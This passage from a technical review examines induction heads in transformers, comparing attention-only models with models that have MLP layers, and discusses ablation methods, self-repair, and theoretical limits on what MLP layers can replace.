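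| Overall | strong / strong | strong / medium | medium / medium |

For large models they also argued from examples of induction heads that do more abstract things than copying, and by extrapolating from the small models. They rated the first argument only as plausibility and the second only as analogy.

The two columns for small models differ in three rows, and only in the rating for the stronger claim. The overall row repeats the strongest rating from the rows above it, so it differs because the row on removing heads does. In the attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appears to come from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. With MLP layers, some of it could come from attention and MLP layers acting together, which makes the effect of removing a head harder to interpret. Olsson and colleagues call this evidence "only suggestive", which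 seems more cautious than the "medium, causal" in their table.

The mechanistic evidence also differs. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" argues by elimination that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning in a two-layer attention-only model. The only other plausible source is heads that copy earlier tokens without matching prefixes, and one-layer models have such heads but show little in-context learning. MLP layers add other possible sources, so the argument doesn't apply to models that have them. For those models, the paper gives no rating to the mechanistic evidence that induction heads are the main source.

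Readers could take the "strong" mechanistic rating for small models with MLP layers to mean that someone had traced the circuit through the weights of such a model, which the researchers say they could not do. The rating rests on a more general argument. A head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next must improve the predictions on at least some repeated text. This is a good argument for a weaker claim than a traced circuit would support, and it holds however the head finds the earlier occurrence.

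The correlational evidence is probably weaker for models with MLP layers. Olsson and colleagues raise the possibility that the phase change is when a model learns to combine the outputs of different layers in general. Induction heads would then be only one of several results, and the others could also improve in-context learning. A model with MLP layers has more components to combine, since a head can feed an MLP layer as well as another head. The same rise to 0.4 nats could therefore have a somewhat different mix of causes in the two series.

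### How far to trust the comparison

#### One run per model

Training starts from random weights, so two runs of the same design can end up with different heads performing the same function. Olsson and colleagues trained each model once, which is a much bigger problem for identifying differences between the two series than for identifying what they share. All ten models with at least two layers, five in each series, went through the phase change, as did the models trained on books. If the phase change depended on favorable starting weights, at least one of these models should have missed it.

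The differences have no such support. The flatter pattern of effects and the loss spike each appear in one model, and the move to the second-to-last layer appears in two. If the four-layer models were trained again, the one with MLP layers might show the usual peaks and the attention-only one might not.

#### The date of the phase change

Olsson and colleagues place the phase change at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in their general discussion and at roughly 1 to 3 billion in their description of the small models. They do not explain the difference.

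The discrepancy affects their check of whether a planned change in the training settings could have caused the phase change. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights, rose gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, a common practice called warm-up. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, dropped at step 4,750, or about 5 billion tokens. If the phase change ran from 1 to 3 billion tokens, warm-up overlapped with its first quarter. If it ran from 2.5 to 5 billion, warm-up had already finished, but weight decay dropped right at the end. Their statement that weight decay changed well after the phase change fits only the earlier window.

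Neither setting can be the whole cause, because the one-layer models followed the same schedule and had no phase change, while a one-layer model with a modified attention layer had one. The schedule could still influence the timing. Both series followed it, so the phase change happening at a similar point in both is weaker evidence than it looks that MLP layers don't affect the timing. A run with a shorter or longer warm-up would have helped settle this, but Olsson and colleagues report none.

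#### Unequal numbers of weights

Removing the MLP layers from a transformer also removes most of its weights. Olsson and colleagues do not give the width of the MLP layers in the small models, but one of their larger models also has six layers, 768 numbers per position and 12 heads per layer. It has 42 million weights outside the embeddings, which is the number expected if its MLP layers have the usual width of four times 768. At that width, the MLP layers hold about two thirds of the weights outside the embeddings. For a GPT-2 model with 768 numbers per position, the online calculator *GPT-2 Parameter Counter* lists 56.7 million weights in the MLP layers and 28.3 million in the attention layers.

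If the small models also used the fourfold width, the numbers of weights, in millions and without the embeddings, are as follows.

| Layers | Attention only | With MLP layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 14.2 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 21.2 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 28.3 |
| 5 | 11.8 | 35.4 |
| 6 | 14.2 | 42.5 |

At equal depth, a model with MLP layers has three times as many weights as the same model without them. A difference between the two could come from the MLP layers themselves or from the larger size. One way to separate these explanations would be to train attention-only models with more heads or a wider residual stream, so that both models have the same number of weights.

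The existing runs already include two pairs of models with the same number of weights but different depths. The first pair is a one-layer model with an MLP layer and a three-layer attention-only model, and only the three-layer model goes through the phase change. This is good evidence that whether induction heads form depends on the number of attention layers, not the number of weights. The second pair is a two-layer model with MLP layers and a six-layer attention-only model. Both go through the phase change and end up with roughly the same in-context learning score.

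These matches are weaker evidence about differences of degree, because comparing models of different depths could not show whether MLP layers make induction heads form slightly earlier or contribute slightly less.

#### A score that hardly varies

After the phase change, the in-context learning score is about 0.4 nats for nearly every model that Olsson and colleagues measured, from two layers to 13 billion parameters. Larger models predict better, but they gain most of their advantage over smaller ones within the first ten tokens of a text, which the score leaves out.

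The score is nearly the same for a tiny model and one a thousand times its size, so it would probably also miss a moderate contribution from MLP layers. This makes the agreement between the two series less informative. If MLP layers did some of the in-context learning and induction heads did correspondingly less, the score could still be 0.4. Detecting such a shift requires looking at what happens when particular components are missing, and the two series are hardest to compare on that evidence.

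### Later comparisons

Neel Nanda, a co-author of both Anthropic papers, later trained small models for other researchers to study. They have one to four layers and come in an attention-only version and in versions with MLP layers, including one that uses GELU, the nonlinear function in GPT-2, and one that uses SoLU, which is meant to make neurons easier to interpret. Anyone can load them with TransformerLens, a software library Nanda created for this kind of research.

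His *Induction Mosaic* covers these models and others, about 40 in all. He measured what is essentially the prefix-matching score of every head in each model. Each model has its own grid, with a column for every layer and a coloured cell for every head, so a reader can compare the attention-only and GELU grids for the same number of layers to see where the induction heads are.

The mosaic is a useful catalogue, but it can't replace the paired runs. Nanda measured only attention, so a head that matches prefixes and then lowers the probability of the attended token would look the same as an induction head. The grids describe finished models and don't show when the heads formed or how much any head contributes to the loss. He also draws no conclusions about the difference between the attention-only models and the others.

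Nobody appears to have repeated Olsson and colleagues' comparison with several random starts for each model. The closest data are repeated runs of the Pythia language models, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. These models all have MLP layers and no attention-only counterparts, but they could still show how much the timing and placement of induction heads vary between runs, and therefore whether a one-layer shift, like the one in the five- and six-layer models, is larger than chance would produce.

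## Measuring a head's contribution when MLP layers are present

Olsson and colleagues call ablations "by far our strongest evidence" that induction heads drive in-context learning, but they treat the results as conclusive only for small attention-only models. The results for models with MLP layers are only suggestive, because the effect of removing one head in those models depends on what the other heads write at the same position.

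### Two ways to remove a head

In a full ablation, researchers replace the head's output with zeros and let every later layer compute as usual from the altered residual stream. All later queries, keys and values can change, so later heads may attend to different tokens.

All the ablations that Olsson and colleagues show are pattern-preserving, which takes two runs:

1. They run the intact model on a text, save the attention pattern of every head and discard the logits.
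2. They run the model on the same text again with the head's output set to zero, and force every head to use its saved pattern.

Later heads then attend where they did before, and only the information they copy can change.

The two methods give very different results for a previous-token head. In the toy model that reads A B C A and predicts B, a full ablation of the previous-token head leaves the previous-token blocks empty. The match scores are all 0, so the induction head spreads its attention evenly over the four tokens. The logits become 2.5 for A and 1.25 for each of B and C, and the probability of B falls from 98% to 18%. With the pattern-preserving method, the induction head keeps 94.8% of its attention on B. It copies from the current-token blocks, where the previous-token head never writes, so the probability of B stays at 98%.

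The circuit needs both a previous-token head and an induction head, but the pattern-preserving method attributes the prediction only to the induction head. The ablations of the small models therefore can't show how much in-context learning depends on previous-token heads.

### Why the contributions add up without MLP layers

If the attention patterns are frozen, the logits of an attention-only model are a sum over paths, so removing a head subtracts exactly the terms for the paths that pass through it. The direct path depends only on the current token, so it can't contribute to in-context learning. All of the model's in-context learning must therefore come from the heads, and removing them one at a time is a principled way to divide it among them.

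The division is still approximate. Removing either head in a two-head path removes the whole path, so the path counts once for each head, although such paths mattered little in the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues tested. Layer normalization also rescales whatever remains after a removal.

A third complication is that the in-context learning score is based on loss, and heads' effects on the loss don't add up even when their effects on the logits do. Suppose the correct token has one competitor, and the two have equal logits until two heads each add 2 to the correct token's logit. The loss is 0.018 nats with both heads, 0.127 with one and 0.693 with neither. Removing either head alone raises the loss by 0.109 nats, which makes 0.218 for the two separate removals, whereas removing both together raises it by 0.675. Single removals can therefore understate the combined effect of similar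 heads, even in an attention-only model.

### How an MLP layer breaks the sum

In a model with MLP layers, in-context learning still depends entirely on attention heads, because only they bring in information from earlier tokens. But removing heads one at a time no longer shows how much of the in-context learning each head contributes.

Suppose two heads write the values *h*₁ = 1 and *h*₂ = 1 into the direction that an MLP layer reads, and only the MLP layer's output affects the logit of the correct token. The table shows the output for two possible MLP layers, with a plain sum for comparison, where ReLU(*x*) = max(0, *x*).

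| What determines the output | Both heads | One head removed | Both removed | Sum of the two single effects | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ + *h*₂ (no MLP layer) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂) − ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

In the second row, one head is enough to produce the full output. Removing either head changes nothing, so testing heads one at a time would suggest that neither matters. In the third row, the neuron needs both heads, so removing either one eliminates the output, and each head gets credit for all of it. Since the heads are interchangeable, the natural division in both cases is half each, which neither experiment gives. Freezing the attention patterns doesn't help, because the nonlinearity is in the MLP layer.

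Olsson and colleagues mention a mechanism that uses two heads but works reasonably well with one. They also warn that removing a head can break a neuron by shifting its effective bias, even if the head has no meaningful role. Take a neuron that computes ReLU(*x* + *h* − 1), where *x* is a useful signal of 0.8 and *h* comes from a head that writes 1 on every text. The head carries no information, but it cancels the −1. Setting *h* to zero drops the neuron's output from 0.8 to 0, so the head appears to be responsible for the whole signal.

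### Compensation in trained models

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested how a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family responds to the removal of a layer. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport a player plays. For each layer, they measured two effects on the logit of the model's preferred answer. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises that logit while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let later layers recompute their outputs. They drew replacements from 15 other prompts.

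Removing a layer should also damage the layers that use its output, so the total effect should be at least as large as the layer's direct effect. For most layers and prompts, it was smaller. When attention layer 18 was removed, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Late MLP layers lower the logit of the preferred answer in the intact model, and they lower it less when an attention layer that promotes that answer is missing.

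The two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit of the later response to a layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance, and almost all of the response came from MLP layers. In earlier layers, attention accounted for much more of the response. McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers and tested only factual recall, so the 70% figure is not an estimate for induction heads.

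In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual heads from models running on ordinary text. In their main experiment, they ran Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a million tokens from its training data. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and compared the drop in the correct token's logit with the head's direct effect. The difference is the self-repair, so if a head adds 0.5 to the logit directly but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it rarely restored the full effect. It also varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

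Rushing and Nanda found two mechanisms that offset the removal of a head. One is layer normalization, which divides the final vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so the division amplifies the remaining contributions. This offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider this figure rough. Attention-only models also have layer normalization, so MLP layers are not responsible for this share.

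The other mechanism involves a small number of MLP neurons that oppose a head's effect in the intact model and oppose it less when the head is removed. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the single most responsive neuron compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Which neurons respond depends on the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens.

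#### Opposition and backup

When later components respond to a head's removal, the measured loss may or may not reflect what the head contributed in the intact model. Suppose a head adds *x* to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7*x* in reaction. Removing the head lowers the logit by 0.3*x*, which is the head's true net contribution, so its direct effect of *x* is misleading. But if a backup head does nothing until the first head is missing, removing the first head barely lowers the logit, even though that head was contributing to it in the intact model.

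Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair comes from later components that already oppose the signal in the intact model. They asked four language models whether statements were true, found one or two MLP neurons in each that accounted for more than half of the verdict, and gradually changed the signal in those neurons. Of the 81 later components they tracked, 68 responded in proportion to the change, and 52 of these moved against it. A component that switched on only after a failure would instead show a threshold. Their evidence comes mainly from a true-or-false task, and they selected the components for their links to words about truth, so it may not describe how a model responds to a missing induction head.

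Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that even without ablation, adjacent layers, both attention and MLP, partly cancel each other's output in five of seven model families. They did not find this in GPT-2, the source of some of the best-known examples of backup behaviour.

One example is GPT-2 small's completion of "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. Three heads do much of the copying of the correct name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowers the margin between the two names, initially 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual removals. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads from this circuit that their method could reach, and seven responded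 in proportion, all in the opposing direction. The two papers therefore disagree about whether the backup heads are idle in the intact model, but on either account, removing one head at a time is a poor guide to what the group does.

#### What is known about induction heads

Rushing and Nanda remark that previous-token and induction heads "don't seem to be self-repaired", but they call this observation anecdotal. If it holds up, ablating a single head would measure its contribution more reliably for induction heads than for the heads they studied.

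Two later results point the other way. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) measured how ten heads in GPT-2 interact when the model chooses between two names. The two heads that could most easily replace each other were an induction head and a duplicate-token head, which attends to earlier copies of the current token. The pair that depended most on working together also included an induction head. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found that in GPT-2 XL, removing ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Other heads and MLP layers supplied 0.51 of this by contributing more to the answer. Retrieval heads do a similar job to induction heads, but the categories differ, so I would treat this result as suggestive.

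### Remedies in current use

#### Replacing the output with something more ordinary

Replacing a head's output with zeros may give it a value unlike any it normally has. Mean ablation instead uses the head's average output over many texts, and resample ablation uses its output on a different text. Mean ablation completely fixes the problem in the effective-bias example, because the head's average output is 1 and so the neuron's threshold doesn't change.

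The choice of replacement causes its own problems. Suppose the two heads in the earlier table write 1 on half of all texts and 0 on the rest, so that their averages are 0.5. If one head is enough, replacing both with their averages still gives an output of 1, so the experiment shows no loss on the texts where the heads write 1. The error appears only on the other texts, where the output rises from 0 to 1. If both heads are necessary, replacing one lowers the output by 0.5 on the texts where the heads write 1, and replacing both lowers it by 1, so in this case the effects add up. Ahmad and colleagues make a similar point when they call zero, mean and resample ablation uncalibrated doses of the same intervention.

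Researchers still use zero, mean and resample ablation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) found that mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another, so it used zeros and treated a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, includes optimal ablation, which searches for the constant vector that damages the model least. Even optimal ablation can't remove the effect of layer normalization. On the tokens where one Pythia-160M head had its largest direct effects, Rushing and Nanda found that ablating the head shortened the final vector 91% of the time with resampling, 99% with the mean and 100% with zeros.

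Ablating a head at the wrong point in the computation can matter more than the choice of replacement value. A matrix mixes the outputs of all the heads in a layer, so zeroing a block of numbers after this step does not isolate one head. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), effects measured this way had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones on a copying task, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads had none in common.

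#### Following one path at a time

Path patching changes what one component passes to another and freezes the rest of the model so that nothing else can compensate. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied it to induction heads in an attention-only model. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) used it on a language model solving syllogisms and traced the input of an important late head to four earlier induction heads.

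Path patching shows which connections exist and how much each one matters while all the others stay as they were. If two heads feed one neuron and either is sufficient, patching the path from just one of them to the MLP layer still changes nothing. Because the frozen components can't respond to the patch, the result also doesn't measure how much worse the model would be without the head.

#### Removing several heads together

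Joint ablation is the most direct way to detect heads that replace each other. Gong and colleagues first remove a group of heads known to be important, then look for heads whose removal now has a larger effect than before. On the name task, this ranked a known backup above an unrelated head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when heads were ranked by the effect of removing each one alone and 50% by chance. However, the researchers have to choose the first group, and the method finds only backups for that group.

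Testing every combination of heads is impractical because a six-layer model with 72 heads has 2,556 pairs and nearly 60,000 triples, and each would need its own run. Removing all the induction heads at once takes a single experiment. It would show how much in-context learning depends on them as a group, but not how much each head contributes or how much of the drop comes from MLP layers that rely on them.

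A joint result can also be hard to interpret. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that removing two heads one at a time from a transformer that classifies particle jets lowered the output margin by amounts that sum to 2.244, but removing both together lowered it by only 0.732. The paper interprets this as redundancy. The third row of the table above shows that the joint effect would also be smaller than the sum if a neuron needed both heads, so this result alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

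Few experiments remove heads and MLP neurons together, but *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) does so in language models trained for medicine. In the one model with a clear interaction, AlphaMed-8B, removing both had an effect about 24% smaller than the sum of the separate effects. The researchers call this result a single unreplicated measurement.

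## What an MLP layer can and cannot replace

An MLP layer can take over some of the computation in the induction circuit, but it can't move information between positions because it works on one position at a time.

### One attention layer followed by an MLP layer

In a one-layer model, the MLP layer comes after the attention heads, so it can't change where they attend, but it can still change the prediction. In the earlier pair of texts, A B D C A and D B A C A, no head can attend to the right continuation both times. But if the residual stream contains positions, as in GPT-2, heads can copy positions along with tokens. One head might write "A at position 1" and another "B at position 2" into the vector at position 5. A neuron that responds only when both are present and the current token is A could then raise the logit of B.

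This amounts to a lookup table. With one neuron for each combination of a position, a matching token and a following token, the table would need about 1.3 trillion neurons for a vocabulary of 50,000 and a text of 512 tokens. An MLP layer in a model with 768 numbers per position usually has 3,072 neurons. More efficient designs would need fewer neurons, but they would still need a record, at the last position, of which tokens stood where in the text. Each head adds only one vector to that position, which limits how much of the text the record can hold.

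### How large a one-layer model would have to be

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that this limit becomes more severe as the text gets longer. In their version of the task, the model must output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a special symbol if there was none. They measure a model's size by the product *hmp*, where *h* is the number of heads, *m* is the number of entries in each position's vector and *p* is the number of bits of precision. A one-layer transformer that solves the task for texts of *n* tokens over a three-symbol alphabet must have *hmp* = Ω(*n*) (Theorem 1), so its size must grow at least in proportion to *n*.

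The proof uses a standard communication problem. Alice has a string of *k* bits, and Bob has a number *i*. Alice sends Bob one message, and he then has to name her *i*th bit. Because Alice doesn't know *i*, she has to send at least *k* bits.

Alice and Bob can turn this problem into a text for the transformer. Alice's bits fill every second position, and each bit follows one of Bob's tokens, which is "?" before the bit he wants and 0 before the others. The text ends with another "?". If Alice has 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second bit, the text is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?. The token after the first "?" is 0, the bit Bob wants.

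A head's output at the last position is a weighted average over the text. In a one-layer model, what each token adds depends only on that token, its position and the final "?". Alice and Bob can therefore each add up the contributions of their own tokens without knowing the other's. To combine the two sums, Bob needs Alice's average vector, which has *m* numbers, and the logarithm of her total weight. Sanford and colleagues show that rounding these to 3*p* bits is accurate enough. For *h* heads, Alice's message has at most *C·hmp* bits, where *C* is a constant, and Bob can then finish the computation and read off the answer. Since Alice must send at least *k* bits and *n* = 2*k* + 1, *hmp* is at least (*n* − 1)/(2*C*).

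The argument fails for a transformer with two attention layers because the key at one of Alice's positions can contain Bob's token from the position before, so Alice can no longer compute her share alone. Two layers are enough with a fixed number of heads, a fixed vector length and a precision that grows only with the logarithm of *n*, provided the alphabet has at most *n* symbols.

Sanford and colleagues let any function process each position's vector before the heads act, and any function process it afterwards, so their theorem covers an MLP layer of any width on either side of the attention layer. The MLP's width doesn't count towards *hmp*. Their strongest assumption is that the model must be right on every text. A one-layer model could fail this test and still do well on most of the repetition in ordinary language.

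The theorem also doesn't rule out induction in the one-layer models that Olsson and colleagues trained. Each model's residual stream has 768 numbers per position, which at 16 bits each can hold about 12,000 bits. For a text of 512 tokens, Alice has 255 bits to send, or about 4,000 if each of her tokens could be any of 50,000. The models had enough room to record the whole text, but training did not produce induction heads in them, even with an MLP layer. Sanford and colleagues report a similar result from the synthetic-data experiments in *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), where one-layer transformers were difficult to train on the induction task but two-layer transformers could learn it.

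### Smeared keys

In the modified architecture that let a one-layer model go through the phase change, Olsson and colleagues replaced each head's key at position *j* with a mixture of two keys:

*kⱼ* ← σ(α) *kⱼ* + (1 − σ(α)) *kⱼ₋₁*.

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α is a single number that each head learns in training. They call these smeared keys. If σ(α) is 1, the head is ordinary. If σ(α) is 0, the key at each position contains only the previous token's key, so the head can match prefixes without a previous-token head.

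The head's behavior depends strongly on σ(α). Take the text A B C A from the earlier worked example, and suppose a full match between a query and a key scores 4. The last position puts 94.8% of its attention on B when σ(α) is 0, and about 90% when σ(α) is 0.1. At 0.5, the head matches the token itself as strongly as the token before, so it puts 32% of its attention on each of the two As and on B, and mostly copies A. Training has to move σ(α) well below 0.5 for the head to do induction, but this is a much smaller task than forming a second head in an earlier layer.

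Olsson and colleagues expected that if induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys would go through the phase change, and deeper models might do so earlier. If induction heads are only one of several major sources, they expected part of the improvement to come early and the rest at the usual time. The one-layer result fits the first prediction, and the two-layer model with smeared keys went through the phase change earlier than an ordinary two-layer model. The earlier change makes sense because the induction head no longer depends on a previous-token head forming first.

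The experiment's implications for models with MLP layers are less clear. Olsson and colleagues describe building and training the smeared-key models like their other small models, which came both with and without MLP layers, but the description does not specify which kind they used. If the smeared-key models had MLP layers, the experiment shows directly that the missing key information was what held back a one-layer model with an MLP layer. If they had none, this conclusion depends on the argument that an MLP layer could not have supplied the information because it acts after the keys are computed. I find that argument convincing, but in that case the experiment did not test it.

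The results also provide little evidence about depth, because the smeared-key models had only one or two layers. The main text, however, mentions models that are "two-layer and larger". Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large increase in in-context learning, and they warn against strong inferences about large models.

#### Other ways to supply the previous token

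Some recent language models, called hybrids, replace most of their full attention layers with layers that use less compute and either process the text recurrently or attend only to a short window of recent tokens. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, tested whether these replacement layers do the job of a previous-token head. Their prompts contain pairs such as "Anna Oslo" and later repeat "Anna". They disrupted the information that the replacement layers had written at the position of the earlier "Oslo", which reduced the margin between the right answer and a distractor. Then they restored the original key in the next full attention layer and left everything else disrupted.

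In a recurrent hybrid with 79 million parameters, the disruption lowered the margin by 2.71, and restoring the key recovered 2.68 of this. In the released model Qwen3.5-4B, the margin fell by 1.44 and restoring the key recovered 1.42. In a hybrid with 318 million parameters, restoring the key recovered 83% of the loss. Restoring queries, values or keys at other positions recovered much less. Among the hybrids with attention windows, the one with the narrowest window developed this behaviour earliest, which resembles the earlier phase change with smeared keys.

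A previous-token head can therefore be replaced, but only by components that can pass information from one position to the next. In a small test model whose recurrent layer had a strong memory, Cheng and colleagues found good recall with hardly any information about the previous token in the keys. The model instead read the answer from the recurrent memory, which an MLP layer lacks.

### Matching on several preceding tokens

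An MLP layer is more useful once the heads have brought in the necessary tokens. Suppose a text is A B C D B D A B. The current token, B, has occurred twice before, followed once by C and once by D, so a head that matches on one token favours C and D equally. With in-context n-gram matching, a head matches on the last two tokens, A and B, finds only one earlier occurrence, and predicts C.

The direct way to match on several preceding tokens is to use several heads in the first layer, for example one for each token that the keys and queries need. Wang and colleagues do this in their Theorem 3.3, which needs no MLP layer and bounds the error. Models with a dozen heads per layer have enough heads for this, and it could explain some of the matching on two tokens that Scherlis found in Redwood's attention-only models.

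Ekbote and colleagues (2025) proved in *What One Cannot, Two Can* that one head in each of two attention layers is enough for matches of any length *k* if there are MLP layers between them. Earlier constructions needed either more heads in the first layer or a third attention layer. In their construction, the first head mixes the *k* preceding tokens into a single vector, with weights that triple at each step back, and an MLP then decodes the mixture.

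#### The construction for two tokens

For *k* = 2, the first head gives weight 1 to the token one position back and weight 3 to the token two positions back. (The softmax divides both by 4, which makes no difference here.) The weights have to differ because an equal mixture would be the same for A B as for B A. The table shows the mixture at each position from the third onwards, where each letter stands for that token's one-hot vector. The last column gives the mixture's cosine similarity to the query that the last position needs, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way.

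| Position | Token | Mixture of the two preceding tokens | Similarity to 3A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C | 3A + B | 1.0 |
| 4 | D | 3B + C | 0.3 |
| 5 | B | 3C + D | 0.0 |
| 6 | D | 3D + B | 0.1 |
| 7 | A | 3B + D | 0.3 |
| 8 | B | 3D + A | 0.3 |

These mixtures serve as keys. The query at position 8 should represent the last two tokens in the same format, with weight 1 on the nearer token and 3 on the farther one, which gives 3A + B. But the head at position 8 has written 3D + A, because it attends to the two tokens before the current one. This gives A the wrong weight and includes D, which is one token too far back.

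The MLP has to remove D, and to do that it has to find out which token stood two positions back. In any such mixture, a token's coefficient is 0 if it stood at neither position, 1 if it stood only one back, 3 if it stood only two back, and 4 if it stood at both. A threshold of 1.5 therefore picks out the token two back in every case. One neuron for each token in the vocabulary subtracts 1.5 from that token's coefficient and sets negative results to zero. At position 8, only the neuron for D stays active, and layer normalization rescales its output to 1. (The general formula in the paper gives a threshold of 1 here, and its explanation in words gives 1.5. Both work.)

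The next MLP layer multiplies the mixture by 3 to get 9D + 3A, subtracts 9D, and adds the current token, B, which is still in the residual stream. The second attention head compares the result, 3A + B, with the keys. If the head multiplies the similarities by 10 before the softmax, 99.7% of the attention among these six positions goes to C. The construction also marks the first *k* positions, which have too few predecessors, so that the head ignores them.

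Longer matches work the same way, because the weight on the farthest token always exceeds the sum of the other weights. For three tokens the weights are 1, 3 and 9, and the nearer two add up to 4. Longer matches require more precision because different contexts can produce very similar mixtures, and the guaranteed distance between them shrinks in proportion to 1/3*ᵏ*. The number of bits per parameter that Ekbote and colleagues need grows with both *k* and the logarithm of the text's length.

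#### What the MLP saves

In the same paper, Ekbote and colleagues give a version with two heads in the first layer. The second of these heads attends to the current token as well as the preceding ones, so it writes 3A + B at position 8 directly. This version works without an MLP layer if layer normalization acts on the queries and keys, apart from an error that vanishes as the text gets longer. The MLP therefore replaces one attention head. It can do this because the other head's mixture at position 8 already contains A, the token that the replaced head would add. It could not replace both heads, since the vector at position 8 would then contain only B.

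In the proof, an MLP layer reduces the minimum number of heads by one, but the construction would be impractical in a language model. It needs 6*S* + 3 numbers per position for a vocabulary of *S* tokens. With 50,000 tokens, that is about 300,000 numbers per position and 825 billion parameters. A trained model would have to use a much more compressed encoding, and the proof doesn't establish whether the decoding step would still work with one.

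#### What training finds

Ekbote and colleagues acknowledge that their proof, like Wang and colleagues' Theorem 3.1, doesn't show that training finds such weights. Their training result covers only matches on a single token. They assume that the MLP already gives the correct output, and they train only the first head's position weights and one number that sets how sharply the second head attends. For a single token, the query is just the current token, which the residual stream supplies anyway. The training result therefore leaves out decoding, the interesting part of what the MLP does.

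Their experiments give some support for the first half of the construction. They trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on random sequences of two symbols, where each symbol depended on the previous three. The first head learned to attend to the three preceding tokens, with more weight on those farther back and almost none beyond the third, as in the construction. The second head's attention came close to the ideal pattern. But attention patterns can't show what the MLP does, and two symbols are far easier to separate than the vocabulary of a language model. It would help to know whether the neurons in these models isolate the oldest token.

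Ekbote and colleagues use the MLP only for exact matches. In a separate theorem by Wang and colleagues, MLP layers let the second head match tokens by a more general measure of similarity.

### An MLP that receives the whole text

The limits above come from where an MLP layer sits in a transformer. An MLP that receives the whole context at once can learn from it without attention. In *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2024) trained such networks on synthetic tasks and compared them with transformers given the same amount of training computation.

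Their classification task is the closer of the two to induction. Each input contains eight labelled points and a query point from the same cluster as at least one of them. The model must find a matching point and give its label. When the training data contained enough different clusters, the MLPs learned to use the labels in the context instead of just memorizing the clusters. With enough computation, MLPs and transformers both reached a loss near zero. On a related task, in which the model is given five points on a circle and picks the one closest to a query, the MLPs did better than the transformers and needed less computation.

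In the regression task, the model sees pairs of inputs and outputs that follow a linear rule and has to predict the output for a new input. The rule changes from one sequence to the next. The MLPs came close to the best possible error on short contexts but failed completely with more than 26 examples. Transformers did not fail in this way, and neither did MLP-Mixers, which alternate between MLPs that work within a position and MLPs that work across positions.

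An MLP of this kind has separate weights for every position in its input, so it has to learn the same response to a match separately at position 3 and at position 300. It also becomes very large. For a text of 512 tokens with 768 numbers each, connecting the 393,216 inputs to only 3,072 neurons takes 1.2 billion weights, while the whole six-layer transformer with MLP layers described earlier has about 42 million outside its embeddings. Tong and Pehlevan used short contexts and unlimited synthetic data, and they did not test language. Their results are good evidence that in-context learning doesn't require attention in principle, but they don't apply to the MLP layers of a transformer, which never receive the whole text.

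### Attention heads that imitate neurons

Attention heads can replace an MLP layer much more easily than an MLP layer can replace attention heads. A lemma in *Is In-Context Universality Enough?* (2025) states that attention heads can apply a fixed weight matrix, using one head per row. Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, also covered the nonlinear part of an MLP layer, proving that one attention head can compute exactly what one neuron computes for a family of activation functions that includes SiLU and close approximations of ReLU and GELU.

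An attention head can compute the activation function SiLU(*x*) = *x*σ(*x*). Huben and Morris add a special token to the text and let each position attend only to itself and to that token. If a position's attention scores are *x* for itself and 0 for the special token, the softmax gives them weights σ(*x*) and 1 − σ(*x*). If their values are also *x* and 0, the head outputs *x*σ(*x*). For *x* = 2, the position puts 88% of its attention on itself and the output is 1.76; for *x* = −2, it puts 12% on itself and the output is −0.24.

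This conversion turns an MLP layer with 3,072 neurons into 3,072 heads, in a model that had 12 heads per layer. The restriction on where these heads may attend is also unusual. Huben and Morris show that ordinary heads can approximate this restriction arbitrarily closely, but the approximation requires adding an entry to each position's vector for every position in the text, and they expect such a model to train poorly.

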